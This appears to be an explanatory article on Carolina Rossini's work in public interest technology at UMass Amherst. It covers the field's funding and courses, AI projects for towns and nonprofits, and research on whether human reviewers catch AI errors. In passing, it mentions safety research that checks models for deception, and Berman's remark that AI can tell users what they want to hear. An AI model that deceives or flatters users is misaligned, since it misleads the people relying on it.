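# Carolina Rossini's work on public interest technology and AI at UMass Amherst

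## Public interest technology and Rossini's role at UMass Amherst

Carolina Rossini is a Brazilian technology lawyer who directs programs at the cross-campus Public Interest Technology Initiative (PIT@UMass) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. She is also a professor of practice in the university's School of Public Policy, a title for teachers who come from professional work. Her field, public interest technology, covers the design, use and governance of technology for the public good. Its practitioners have technical and non-technical backgrounds, and many now work on artificial intelligence.

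### What the field covers

PIT@UMass describes its aim as promoting the common good and the public interest through "the responsible creation, management, and use of technology". An earlier description referred to developing "socially responsible solutions to the challenges of a technology-driven world". The newer wording is broader because it includes people who never build anything, such as a purchasing officer who decides which software a town buys. Francine Berman, the data scientist who directs the initiative, argues in her book *Better Tech* that technology is more likely to reduce risks when designers consider the public interest from the start (reported in Sanders, 2026, *Francine Berman’s ‘Better Tech’ is a Call to Arms*).

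Two terms recur in this work. A *sociotechnical* view covers a technology and the people, organizations and rules around it. For a program that screens applications for welfare benefits, that includes the caseworkers who read its output, the city's purchase contract and the appeals procedure. *AI governance* means the laws, standards, institutions and working practices that shape how people build and use AI. It includes acts of parliament as well as a town hall's practice of checking a chatbot's answers before sending them out.

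PIT overlaps with technical AI safety research, which tries to make AI models behave as intended. Safety researchers mainly study the model itself. They might train it to refuse requests for malware, or examine its internal workings for signs of deception. A public interest technologist may run some of the same tests, but also has to look beyond the model, because a model can do what its developer intended and still harm people. The developer's intention may have been bad, or the office that uses the model may give people no way to challenge a mistake.

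Corporate responsible-AI work is harder to separate from PIT. Companies employ staff to write AI principles, review products before launch and test them for bias, and a public interest technologist could do the same work. The two differ in who sees the findings and who can act on them. A company reviewer usually reports to managers, who can keep a bad result private or overrule it. A 2026 essay in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, cites OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose decisions are not public, as an example of how accountability has limited effect when it happens in private.

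Still, people who work for companies can be part of the field. *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community* (Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers, 2025) includes public interest roles inside technology companies and government alongside those in nonprofits. A UMass Amherst careers panel on PIT was similarly broad, with a product manager from the company Luminos.AI, an AI fellow working for a Pennsylvania county and a university research fellow. This breadth makes the field easy to enter, but it also makes it hard to tell from a job title whether someone is doing PIT.

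### A test case: auditing benefits software

An engineer who audits the software a city uses to decide benefit claims, and checks only that it applies the eligibility rules as written, is doing quality assurance. If the software contains an AI model, this work starts to overlap with safety testing. The audit becomes public interest technology (PIT) when the engineer also asks who gets wrongly refused, whether a caseworker can reverse a refusal, whether applicants learn the reason, and what the contract lets the city demand of the vendor. If the engineer works for the vendor and the vendor keeps the report private, the audit looks more like corporate responsible-AI work. Publishing the report would bring it much closer to PIT.

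Brazil's social security system shows why the wider questions matter. Maria Alejandra Nicolás and Rafael Cardoso Sampaio studied its use of AI in a 2024 paper summarized in Internet Policy Review's *News and Research articles on Public interest*. The system shortened the waiting list, so an auditor who measured only speed would have approved it. But it also increased automatic refusals, which hurt claimants and widened inequality in services for the poorest and for elderly people.

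Public interest technologists also build tools for public benefits. Sanders highlights one of Berman's examples, GetCalFresh, an app that, as of 2022, helped file 80% of California's applications for SNAP, the US food aid program. That figure measures the app's reach, not how many applicants received food aid or received it sooner than they otherwise would have.

The engineer's audit has precedents. In *Who Has an Interest in “Public Interest Technology”?*, Stapleton, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) list audits of public-sector algorithms, with results open to the public, among the field's forms of direct action. They also ask when researchers should work against a government rather than for it, which complicates the case. An engineer hired by the city has access to the code and the data, but the city may not want to hear the answer. An engineer working for the people refused benefits has clients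 who want the answer, but lacks that access.

### Who decides what the public interest is?

The main objection to public interest technology is that people disagree about what the public interest is, and technologists have no special authority to settle it. Stapleton and colleagues raise this point about local government, which is one of the few places many poor or homeless people can get help. But some scholars argue that local government mainly polices and surveils poor, Black and Brown communities. An engineer who improves a city's fraud detection software might save public money but also cut off help to a family that the software wrongly flags. Taxpayers and the family could both appeal to the public interest.

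Public interest technology has no agreed definition. Knodel and colleagues, who are practitioners at the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, put the debate over the field's boundaries outside the scope of their study. They concluded that the field "remains both defined and plagued by its expansiveness". Berman's introductory course at UMass Amherst also treats the matter as open. In *Bridging Ethics and Technology in a Fast-Changing World*, a 2023 UMass Amherst feature, she lists "What is the public interest in a socio-technical world?" among the questions the class explores.

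Some of its scholars offer a procedure instead. Anne Washington and Joanne Cheung call on technologists to clarify what the "public interest" is, and to be more inclusive and more open about conflicts of interest, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards Defining Public Interest Technology* (2024). In an essay for the research institute Data & Society, which the center introduces in *Keywords of the Datafied State* (2024), they argue that serving the public interest better means bringing hidden negotiations between interests into the open. For the benefits audit, that would mean naming who paid for it, whose losses it counted and whose it left out.

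Earlier work in political theory supports this. Virginia Held argued in *The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (1970) that the phrase "public interest" can be used meaningfully only where a political system exists to decide between rival claims. On that view, technical skill can show who gains and loses from a technology, but it cannot replace the political decision about which losses are acceptable.

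This answers the charge of vagueness reasonably well, since people also use other vague concepts, such as justice. It does less about unequal power, because disclosure shows a refused applicant how officials made a choice without giving that applicant any part in it. The Ford Foundation's *Putting the Public Interest in Front of Technology* goes further by calling on technologists to center the experiences of marginalized groups whom technology has "both targeted and neglected". That gives more guidance than a call for openness, though it will persuade only people who already accept the priority. The foundation is also one of the field's chief funders, which matters because some practitioners in earlier research cited by Knodel and colleagues saw the PIT label itself as "funder-driven".

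### How the field grew

Funders did much to create public interest technology (PIT). In *Public Interest Technology*, a report from the think tank New America, Muñoz, Graubard and colleagues (2018) compare the funders' goal to the growth of public interest law. Civil rights and anti-poverty movements in the United States made public interest law a full-time career in the 1970s, and foundations wanted to do the same for people with technical skills. In 2016, five foundations (Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Mozilla and Open Society) set up $18 million in grants, according to Knodel and colleagues. New America then ran a fellowship for 16 people and began gathering universities to define PIT as an academic subject. The Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN) followed in 2019, backed by New America and the Ford and Hewlett foundations. The network had more than 40 members when UMass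 Amherst announced that it would join, and over 60 by 2023, according to Siegel Family Endowment (2023), one of its funders.

Those numbers count the universities that signed up and don't show whether graduates found work in the field. In 2021, one veteran whom Knodel interviewed still saw no good model for a career in it: "What do you study? Where do you go after?" There were only 11 interviews, mostly with senior people in the United States, and none with anyone who had tried PIT and quit. If anything, that selection should have made the accounts of PIT careers more favorable.

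### Who runs PIT@UMass

Berman and Ethan Zuckerman, a professor of public policy, communication and information, founded PIT@UMass in 2021. According to the UMass Amherst feature, then chancellor Kumble Subbaswamy had recruited Berman with the help of several deans. She had long experience running large institutions, including nearly a decade as director of the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The initiative launched publicly in early 2022, at the same time as the announcement about PIT-UN. The founding, the first courses and the first group of faculty fellows all came before Rossini, who arrived in September 2024.

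As of July 2026, PIT@UMass had a six-member leadership team. Berman was the initiative's director, and Rossini was its programs director. The other members were Zuckerman as research director, Charlie Schweik as associate director, Donna Baron as executive director and Emily Nutwell as director of PIT Pathways.

Sources word Rossini's title differently, but the job is the same. The university's profile calls her "Director of Public Interest Technology (PIT) Programs", while UMass Amherst's *Carolina Rossini awarded research grant by IBM Center*, an announcement about a project on citizens' voice in government AI purchasing, has "director for programs". She still held the job in early December 2026, when her Just Security author page, *Carolina Rossini*, listed her as director for the programs at UMass Amherst and PIT@UMass' *News & Events* showed no change in leadership.

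Credit for particular activities is harder to assign. The core programs PIT@UMass lists are a residential program for new students, student clubs, an introductory class, undergraduate and graduate certificates, internships and a faculty fellowship. Several people on the leadership team contribute to such work, and a title alone cannot show who designed or taught what. Nearly all the public accounts also come from the university, which has an interest in presenting its programs well. They are good evidence of which programs exist and who holds which post, but weaker evidence of what students or communities gained from them.

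### From law to technology policy

Rossini earned her law degree from the University of São Paulo in 2000. From 2004 to 2006 she taught law at Fundação Getúlio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro, and founded and directed its law clinic program, according to UMass Amherst's *Carolina Rossini*. Students in a law clinic learn by working on real legal problems under supervision, which is close to the experiential teaching that PIT programs favor. Rossini was doing this a decade before the foundations' grants. Her case resembles those of several of Knodel's interviewees, who said they had done public interest technology in the early 2000s without having the name for it.

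She later worked for digital rights groups in the United States, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, and Public Knowledge, where she was vice president for international policy. She has also worked for companies, including Facebook and the Spanish telecommunications firm Telefónica. So she has seen technology policy both from groups that press companies to change and from inside such companies. By the standard that Washington and Cheung propose, readers should also know about her corporate jobs when they weigh her views on regulation, and her university profile names both firms.

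Rossini went on to co-found and direct the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank concerned with how societies govern data, including data that crosses borders. These jobs dealt more with the rules around a technology than with its engineering. According to a shorter UMass Amherst profile, she focuses on the "sociotechnical dimensions" of technology development and studies how governance frameworks shape innovation, from soft law (guidelines and standards without binding force) to trade agreements. Someone with this background is likely to ask who signed the contract for an AI system and which country's law applies, and her later papers on AI policy start from questions like these.

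### The New England consortium

For part of 2025, Rossini held a second leadership post outside PIT@UMass, at Public Interest Technology - New England (PIT-NE). This consortium of colleges, universities and partners was founded in October 2023 to train a PIT workforce and strengthen teaching in the region. MIT lists nine members: itself, Boston University, Brown, Olin College of Engineering, Harvard, Northeastern, Tufts, UMass Amherst and Worcester Polytechnic Institute. A university press release that Publicnow (2024) carried that August lists seven colleges and universities, so the membership probably either changed or was counted differently.

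UMass Amherst co-founded the consortium and hired its first executive director, Colette Basiliere, in September 2023, according to MIT's *Public Interest Technology*. Berman co-chaired the leadership committee in 2024, according to PIT@UMass. That July, the White House announced $200,000 for PIT-NE from four private funders: the Ford Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Pivotal and Siegel Family Endowment. In a 2024 conference talk, Basiliere presented a summer program in which undergraduates from across the region learned PIT skills while designing solutions for partner organizations.

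Rossini became interim executive director in February 2025. UMass Amherst (2025) announced on February 18 that she would hold the post until that August. It is not certain whether she left on schedule. A third-party copy of her LinkedIn profile from February 2026 still listed the post as current, but people often leave such entries unedited, and there is no known announcement of an extension or a successor.

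## Teaching and faculty research on responsible AI

UMass Amherst's teaching in public interest technology ranges from a student's first semester to an online certificate for working professionals. Rossini teaches mainly at the upper end of this range. Berman and Emily Nutwell have taught the introductory course. Berman, Zuckerman and Donna Baron meet with the faculty who receive the initiative's research funding.

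### What the programs aim to teach

The undergraduate catalog at UMass Amherst divides the subject into three kinds of knowledge. *Public interest literacy* covers matters such as equity, privacy, safety and sustainability. *Social literacy* means knowing how a society can steer a technology through markets, laws, standards, enforcement agencies or protest movements. *Technical literacy* means understanding how data and information technologies work and how people use them. The university doesn't expect students to master any particular technology.

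For example, a student with all three could explain how police facial recognition software matches faces, ask whom its mistakes would hurt most, and say whether a law, a court or a purchasing rule could stop a bad system. A student with only the technical part might try to make the matching more accurate without asking whether the police should have the tool.

PIT@UMass also trains students to recognize that the impacts of technology "are never neutral", to design around the people affected, and to revise their work as they learn more. Some engineers would dispute the claim about neutrality, but the initiative teaches it as a starting point.

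### The undergraduate route

First-year students of any major can join a residential program in which they live in the same hall and take the introductory course. The program covers responsible uses of technology, what citizens can do to make technology safer, and how it might help with community problems. It "will not focus on coding", according to UMass Amherst's *PIT Residential Academic Program (RAP)*.

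The introductory course, CICS 127, has no prerequisites and no textbook. It starts with the effects of technology on society, then covers how to make, manage and use technology responsibly, and ends with careers in the field and student projects. UMass Amherst's *Classes (CICS 127)* gives writing and speaking nearly as much weight as the subject matter, including practice writing the one- or two-page briefs that officials and managers read. AI was part of the course from its first run in spring 2023, when student teams made posters on regulating AI chatbots, deepfakes on social media, and race and police facial recognition. Some of the posters appear in UMass Amherst's *Classes (CICS 290P)*.

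Students can go on to earn the undergraduate certificate, which is open to every major. It takes 15 credits: CICS 127, one elective in each of the three areas, and a capstone. The capstone can be an internship, a research project, a thesis or an approved course, according to UMass Amherst's *Building a Responsible Approach to Technology*. Under the UMass Amherst catalog's rules, no more than two of the five courses may come from one department, and no more than two may count toward the student's major. The catalog also requires an average of at least 2.00 (a C) across the five.

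These rules make it hard to earn the certificate using only the courses taken for a computer science degree. But the choice of courses is wide enough that two graduates may have only the introductory course in common. One computer science student took a nonprofit management course and English department classes on building an online portfolio. These broadened her education, but an employer can't infer much from the certificate about what its holder knows about AI. There are no known public figures for how many students have enrolled in it or finished it.

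### Rossini's courses and the graduate certificate

A campus list of AI-related courses at UMass Amherst lists Rossini as an instructor for three. One of them, Technology Regulation and Innovation for the Common Good, is shared with Nutwell and met in person twice a week in spring 2026. It is open to undergraduates and graduate students. Junior and senior computer science majors can count it as an elective if they have earned at least a C in an earlier course on social issues in computing.

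The course combines regulation with how companies build products. Students learn about Agile development, in which a team builds and revises software in short cycles, and how governance can fit into that process. For example, a team might review risks in every cycle instead of waiting for a legal check just before launch. Students also role-play, assess risks, and study cases in which technologies upheld or failed public interest values. Five Colleges' *School of Public Policy 590P* gives AI, self-driving cars and digital platforms as examples.

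Rossini teaches the other two courses alone and online. They are the required part of the graduate certificate, which launched in fall 2025:

| Course | What it covers |
|---|---|
| SPP 690G, Technology Law and Policy Governance Trends | AI, social media, financial and health technology, and how geopolitics and economic development affect their regulation |
| SPP 690T, Technology Design via a Public Interest Technology Values Lens | Equity, accountability and inclusion in the design of technology, across 13 broad topics |

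Rossini's UMass Amherst biography says she is leading the development of "a graduate course on PIT" but doesn't name it. It is probably one of these courses, and SPP 690T is the more likely one because public interest technology is its whole subject. SPP 690T ran from January 29 to May 8, 2026, according to UMass Amherst's *Technology Design via a Public Interest Technology (PIT) Values Lens*, so if it is the course in the biography, it is well past development.

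Neither course has a known public syllabus, so the readings, assignments and grading are unclear. According to the published descriptions, students in SPP 690T assess the risks of digital identity systems, facial recognition and data trusts (arrangements for managing data on other people's behalf), while students in SPP 690G judge where existing regulation succeeds or fails. UMass Amherst's *PIT Classes (SPP 690G)* also says the course will help students build a professional network. Both courses use a "flipped" format, in which students watch lectures and read on their own, then meet on Zoom once a week for discussion with Rossini and guest speakers.

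The 9-credit certificate consists of these two courses and an elective. UMass Amherst's *Built for Interdisciplinary Impact* lists five or more hours of work a week for each required course, over 14 to 15 weeks. At the spring 2026 price of $656 a credit, the certificate would cost $5,904 before fees. It is for graduate students in any discipline and for people already working in technology, policy or social causes, who need not be in a degree program.

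To attract students, the university cites projected job growth of 22.2% in "PIT-related roles" from 2023 to 2033. The field has no agreed boundary, so this projection depends heavily on which jobs the analysts counted. Even if those jobs do multiply, employers may not prefer people with this certificate.

The shared course also assumes that "well-designed technology regulation leads to robust and sustainable innovations", and the university's description of SPP 690T presents ethical design as compatible with financial success. It often is, but a company that makes its money by selling location data would lose revenue if it protected its users' privacy, and a graduate who works there will need an argument for privacy that doesn't depend on profit. The case studies of failure give students a chance to look for such conflicts.

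### Does the teaching change what people do?

Critics often argue that teaching ethics to technologists changes how they talk more than how they act, since students learn to say "equity" and "accountability" but then build what their employer asks for.

This objection partly applies to the stated goals of SPP 690T. Students should be able to analyze, assess, imagine and articulate, all of which they could do in a good essay. One goal is to develop a shared vocabulary so that people from law, policy, technology and business can work together. Nutwell and Rossini's course aims more directly at conduct, since students practice decisions through role-play, but a classroom exercise lacks the pressure of a real deadline or a manager who wants to ship a product.

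The initiative has published mainly testimonials about its students' outcomes. UMass Amherst's *Graduate PIT Certificate* collects ten, three from graduate students and seven from undergraduates. Most describe a new perspective. Gregory Boisvert gained "an understandable lens" on changes in technology, and Tara Thwig, who came from human rights work, found "a vocabulary I already understood". A few describe work the students did. Nura Jaradat used the coursework to structure research on surveillance technology and AI governance, and Anoushka Kunder wrote an honors thesis on AI and the displacement of junior software developers. Dev Mehta comes closest to answering the objection, because he says he now begins work on his own product with a community's needs rather than the technology.

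The university chose to publish these ten accounts, so they can't show what a typical student gained. Some of the students may also have cared about these issues before they enrolled. Guy Zwiebel writes that he believed in using technology ethically before he came to UMass, and Angelika Ladia valued meeting people who shared her concerns. In 2023, a teaching assistant on the first introductory course said of her students, "They already get it." If the people who sign up already care, certificate holders might behave better than their classmates even if the courses had changed nothing.

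For a fairer test, researchers could give students a realistic design task before and after a course, without telling them the task was about ethics, and compare them with similar students who hadn't taken the course. Some years later, they could ask the students what they had refused, changed or reported at work. The initiative has apparently published nothing of this kind.

Still, vocabulary is more useful than the objection implies. The engineer who audits benefits software is more likely to look beyond the eligibility rules if a course has taught her to. The harder obstacle is that her manager can overrule her when she finds a problem. No course can give her the authority to act on what she has learned, so even a very good one might show only a modest effect on conduct.

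### The faculty fellows and their projects

PIT@UMass also funds professors' work. Its Faculty Fellows program began in 2022, when the first 11 fellows set out to develop nine new undergraduate courses. Later groups worked on research and capstones, and the theme for 2025–26 was responsible AI. Fellows receive seed funding, meet monthly to discuss one another's work, help host visiting speakers and write a brief final report.

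Seven projects won funding for 2025–26, according to UMass Amherst's *Public Interest Technology Initiative Announces 2025-26 PIT Faculty Fellows in Responsible AI*. Their subjects included AI-written history lessons and dietary advice, and one team planned a graduate course on responsible AI for social scientists. Rossini is not listed as a member of any of the projects.

Youngbin Kwak and Mohammad Atari are studying how people from different cultures work with AI. They are looking at trust, communication and decision-making styles, and aim to make AI assistance fit the person and culture it serves. This matters because blunt corrections from an assistant might seem honest to some users and rude to others, who would then ignore good advice. The project has no known published results.

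Chaitra Gopalappa and Mohammad Derakhshi are working on epidemic models, which health agencies can use to compare ways of slowing a disease. These models usually simulate behavior, such as whether people with HIV stay in treatment, but tend to leave out the conditions behind it. Those conditions, which public health researchers call *social determinants of health*, include poverty, unstable housing and food insecurity. As a result, a model may be able to estimate the effect of a new drug but not of housing support.

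Much of the difficulty is that county statistics may give the share of residents who are poor and the share without stable housing, but not how many are both, or how that combination affects their risk of HIV. The team plans to infer these links from survey figures and unstructured text, then feed them into a simulation whose workings people can inspect. This fellowship was meant to lay the groundwork for a larger research plan. UMass Amherst has reported on a related tool for deciding how to divide money among health and social programs, but the National Science Foundation supported that research, so the tool isn't a result of the fellowship.

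Joe Pater and Virginia Partridge have produced the most so far. They are developing software that transcribes speech into the International Phonetic Alphabet, which represents speech sounds regardless of how a language spells them. Linguists need such transcripts to study pronunciation, and automatic transcription would give them far more data. *Automated phonetic transcription for varieties of English*, by Partridge, Pater and colleagues, describes how they further trained wav2vec 2.0, an existing speech recognition model, on recordings of conversational English. They varied the amount of training data and the mix of ages and genders, and reported good results.

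Partridge and colleagues trained the model on 18,344 samples from 24 speakers and sensibly tested it on 5,079 samples from eight others, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing voices. However, all the speakers came from the same collection of recordings. Success on this test shows that the model can handle new people, but not necessarily unfamiliar dialects, which is where speech software may serve people unequally. It is unclear whether the fellowship paid for any of this research.

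All three teams were due to present "early outcomes" for 15 minutes each at a lunch on April 21, 2026. No final reports from the 2025–26 group are known, but seed funding often takes longer than a year to produce a paper, so their absence is little evidence of the work's quality. The program has since moved on to AI and the future of work, with 11 new fellows. Two of them, Anna Green and Madeline Endres, are asking how students can become expert programmers if AI helps experts but gets in the way of learning, according to UMass Amherst's *PIT Initiative Announces 2026-27 Faculty Fellows*.

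### "AI and Us" and two views of AI's future

The fellows' visiting speakers overlapped with "AI and Us", a series of talks and workshops that the College of Social and Behavioral Sciences ran in 2025–26. The series covered teaching, social science research, work, and AI's place in society. Its UMass Amherst website lists Rossini among 14 people who appear to be the series organizers, but doesn't show who chose which speakers. The guests included Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who investigates how employers use AI to hire and fire, and Alexander Macgillivray, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House.

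In spring 2026, PIT@UMass presented two talks co-sponsored by the series, and their UMass Amherst abstracts give quite different accounts of what should be done about AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, spoke on "AI as Normal Technology", an essay he is turning into a book with Sayash Kapoor. He rejects both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as a potential superintelligence. In his view, even transformative AI will change society slowly, because new methods have to be turned into useful products, and people then have to adopt them. A hospital might have access to an excellent diagnostic model and still need years to change its procedures, training and insurance. It would therefore take rapid adoption across the economy, not just rapid progress in the models, to refute him.

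Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), is more concerned with who builds AI and for what purpose. She argues that technology billionaires are concentrating power and that governments are spending heavily on weapons. She says critics should build prototypes of the technology they want, rather than only objecting to harmful systems once they appear. Her examples include tools that help genocide victims hold social media companies accountable and tools that help speakers of under-resourced languages communicate safely online.

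Both could be right, since AI could spread slowly and still concentrate power. They differ more on how to use the time that a slow spread would allow. If Narayanan is right about the pace, existing institutions have a better chance to adapt, and much of the work is ordinary policy. Gebru's argument is less reassuring, because a slow change directed by the same few companies would still leave most communities without a say. One difficulty with her approach is that a small institute's prototypes may never reach the scale of the products they are meant to replace. Rossini is listed as an organizer, but that is not evidence that she shares either view.

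## Work with towns and nonprofits, and what counts as human oversight

UMass Amherst also teaches people outside the university to use AI, including the staff of local nonprofits. According to the university, Rossini said in July 2026 that the main challenges for these organizations are protecting sensitive data, understanding what vendors do, deciding which tasks they should never delegate to AI, and making sure that human oversight is "meaningful rather than a simple rubber stamp". She also said that AI can bring "real value" to nonprofit work if organizations introduce it thoughtfully.

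Rossini didn't define meaningful oversight, but she contrasted it with a rubber stamp, which implies most of a definition. A rubber stamp is approval that would be given whatever the AI produced. Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer would probably stop a bad output, which requires the knowledge to recognize it, the time to look, and the authority to change or reject it. UK government guidance similarly lists expertise, time and authority, according to GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*.

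Her other three challenges limit what a reviewer can do. Someone who doesn't know how a vendor's software works can't tell where it is likely to fail. Some tasks should stay with people because no reviewer could catch a mistake in time. And checking the output can't undo a leak that happened when a colleague uploaded the file.

### Ignition and the food bank's site visits

Rossini was talking about Ignition, a free 17-week program for nonprofits and other mission-driven organizations in Hampden County in western Massachusetts. The university's Center for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence runs it, and the Irene E. & George A. Davis Foundation funds it. Participants include the Food Bank of Western Massachusetts, the YMCA, Way Finders, HILL for Literacy, Libertas Academy Charter School, Tech Foundry, Square One and the Public Health Institute of Western Massachusetts. Rossini attended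 the workshop on July 16, but it is unclear whether she taught any of it or helped design the program.

Ignition began on June 1, 2026, and its closing event was set for September 25. The program's page, campusGenAI's *Ignition*, lists a commitment of one to two hours a week and three learning paths, from basic use of AI to writing code. The program gives participants access to every major AI model on one platform and promises that their data is secure and won't be used to train AI models. At the July workshop, teams spent a day building prototypes for problems in their own organizations. Tom Bernardin, the center's executive director, told UMass Amherst that AI won't help people who can't explain how they would solve a problem without it.

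The food bank's team worked on the site visits that the food bank uses to support member programs and make sure they comply with regulations. Each visit involves preparation, work on site, many decisions, and follow-up. In July the team was still mapping these steps, and there is no public description of a finished AI tool. As an illustration, suppose the food bank had software that drafted a compliance report from an inspector's notes and photographs of a food pantry.

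The notes might name a family who came in for groceries, or a volunteer who complained about the manager. Ignition's promise about data covers only its own platform, so it wouldn't protect those people if an inspector pasted her notes into a free chatbot. The food bank would need a rule about what staff must remove from their notes before doing that.

If she dictated the notes through a transcription app, the food bank would have to ask the vendor how long it keeps recordings and whether it tells customers when it changes the model. A new version might transcribe some accents less accurately, and staff might notice only when the reports stopped making sense.

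Turning last year's problems into a checklist seems safe to delegate, but deciding to cut off a pantry's food supply doesn't, because families could lose groceries and the pantry's manager should be able to argue with the person who decided.

Finally, someone has to approve the report. A supervisor who approves 20 drafts in an afternoon without opening the inspectors' notes isn't really reviewing them. To review a draft properly, she needs the photographs next to it, time to compare them, and the authority to send the report back. She also has to look for omissions, because if the inspector photographed a broken refrigerator and the AI left it out, she couldn't tell from the draft alone.

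### The Belchertown workshop

On February 25, 2026, PIT@UMass held a half-day workshop on AI safety and literacy for over 30 employees of Belchertown, a town near Amherst. PIT@UMass lists three themes for the workshop: what AI is and how the town can use it while limiting the risks; which questions to ask so that its use is safe, fair, responsible and under human oversight; and how AI might improve town services in ways that protect and benefit the public. The town's communications committee had approached PIT@UMass, and the two spent more than six months planning the event. Both hope it can become a model for other towns.

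No known account mentions Rossini being at the workshop. PIT@UMass credits the content to Berman, Nutwell, Baron and David Jensen, a professor of AI. A photograph in UMass Amherst's *PIT@UMass Presents Workshop on AI Safety and Literacy to Belchertown Civil Servants* (2026) shows Berman presenting. The Daily Hampshire Gazette, a local newspaper, mentions "a few other staff" without naming them. Rossini may have been among them, but there is no basis for crediting her with the workshop.

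The Gazette reported that the town was already using AI. Its communications committee uses it to transcribe meetings, and the police use it to remove personal details from public records. The community television station asks it which equipment needs replacing. When someone goes missing, AI can scan the fire department's drone footage for the color of the person's clothes.

Some of these uses are much easier to oversee than others. A firefighter can check a patch of red that the AI flags in the drone footage, but if the AI misses the red jacket, nobody will know unless someone watches all the footage, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. The police have the same problem with a Social Security number that the software fails to remove, and they can't take it back once they release the record.

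The committee was also drafting an AI policy for the town's departments that covers images, videos and emails as well as language models. Berman told the Gazette that AI still needs human oversight because it can oversimplify problems, be biased, and tell users what they want to hear. These are good reasons to check a chatbot's answers, but with the drone footage the bigger risk is that the AI misses something. The policy would therefore be more useful if it named, for each use, who checks the result and what they check it against. No final version is known to be public.

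### Student projects for agencies and nonprofits

PIT@UMass and the Center for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence also run AI for the Commonwealth, an internship in which undergraduates build AI tools, mainly for Massachusetts state agencies. The state's technology office is a partner. Fourteen students took part in 2025 and 14 in 2026, when more than 200 applied, according to UMass Amherst. Interns take a course and build a first version in the spring, then finish it in a paid summer job. PIT@UMass' *AI for the commonwealth internship program 2027* offers the next group $22 an hour for 11 weeks. Nutwell is the faculty director, and the published accounts of the program don't mention Rossini.

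In 2025 Dev Mehta and Bhavya Agarwal built a chatbot that answers questions from the technology office's human resources staff and links to the original policy documents. Staff now use it. Mehta says it reached 97% accuracy, but there is no public description of the test. The links are sensible because they let staff check answers quickly. But if that accuracy holds in daily work, only about one answer in 33 will be wrong, and staff who rarely find errors may stop opening the links.

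One 2026 team worked for MassHealth, the state's Medicaid program, on forms that people fill out in languages other than English. The software is meant to extract the text and prepare an English draft, which outside translation companies then review and finalize, according to PIT@UMass (2026). A translator can compare the draft with the original form, so this is a good setting for human review as long as the companies still pay for the time the comparison takes.

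A 2025 tool that helps state caseworkers prioritize special education complaints is harder to oversee. PIT@UMass' *Learn About the 2025 AI4CW Interns and Projects* (2025) explains that the education department had so many complaints that it struggled to meet federal deadlines. A caseworker who opens the first complaint on the list can see whether it is urgent. But if the tool wrongly put an urgent complaint near the bottom, she might not read it until after the deadline.

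The center also hosts Data Science for the Common Good, a separate 11-week summer program. It is free for partner organizations, and more than 70 students have worked with over 25 partners, according to UMass Amherst's *Seeking DS4CG 2026 Partners*. In 2026, students built two AI agents that make promotional materials for the Hampden County YMCA from approved templates, and staff can edit the designs before approving them. Another team built a prototype for HILL for Literacy that uses students' past test results to suggest what teachers should focus on (UMass Amherst, 2026). YMCA staff can easily spot a wrong class time on a flyer, but a teacher would have to form her own view of a child's reading before she could tell that the software's suggestion was wrong.

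### Do people catch AI's mistakes?

Many of these projects depend on a person noticing when the AI is wrong. Recent experiments suggest that people often don't.

In the experiment closest to this kind of work, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026, *LLMs in social services*) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw chatbot-style suggestions, and the researchers controlled how many were wrong. The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly on average. Suggestions that were at least 96% accurate raised the average by 27 percentage points, and even the least accurate suggestions, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised it by 8 points.

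But when a suggestion was wrong, caseworkers did worse than colleagues who had no help. On easy questions, their accuracy fell by about two-thirds, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain because the comparison used only four questions. Caseworkers also couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones, as their ratings of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). And they ignored some good advice, scoring only 65% on hard questions even when their chatbot was always right.

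Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, but at work they could open the policy manual. The experiment may therefore overstate how many errors would get past people who have time to check. However, 37% of participants failed an attention check, and people are unlikely to pay closer attention in a busy office.

How much reviewers catch also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to each check ten tables of figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The workers caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A small bonus for the most accurate workers had no meaningful effect. Workers who had to supply the right figure whenever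 they rejected one rejected fewer. Similarly, a food bank supervisor might approve more bad reports if rejecting one meant rewriting it herself.

Experts don't always catch AI's errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers student work with a deliberately wrong grade, telling some that a person had given it and others that an AI had. When the grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from AI gave revised marks 22% further from the objective grade than those who believed it came from a person. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, and that those who were confident with technology were among the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. This raises a concern about AI training, which often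 aims to build confidence. Ignition's beginner path, for example, is subtitled "Use AI Confidently". The experiment didn't test training, though, and a course could teach people to be confident and still check.

Warning people about AI's errors seems to make them less likely to take on its biases. Vicente and Matute (2026) found this in three experiments with medical scenarios, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Their finding gives some support to workshops like Belchertown's, which covered AI's limitations. The evidence for better displays is weaker. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned how people see the steps an AI agent has taken. People then found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

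### What critics and defenders conclude

Critics think institutions rely far too much on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 40 policies that require it and concluded that people are unable to do what is required of them. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that US policymakers are nevertheless making human review their default safeguard.

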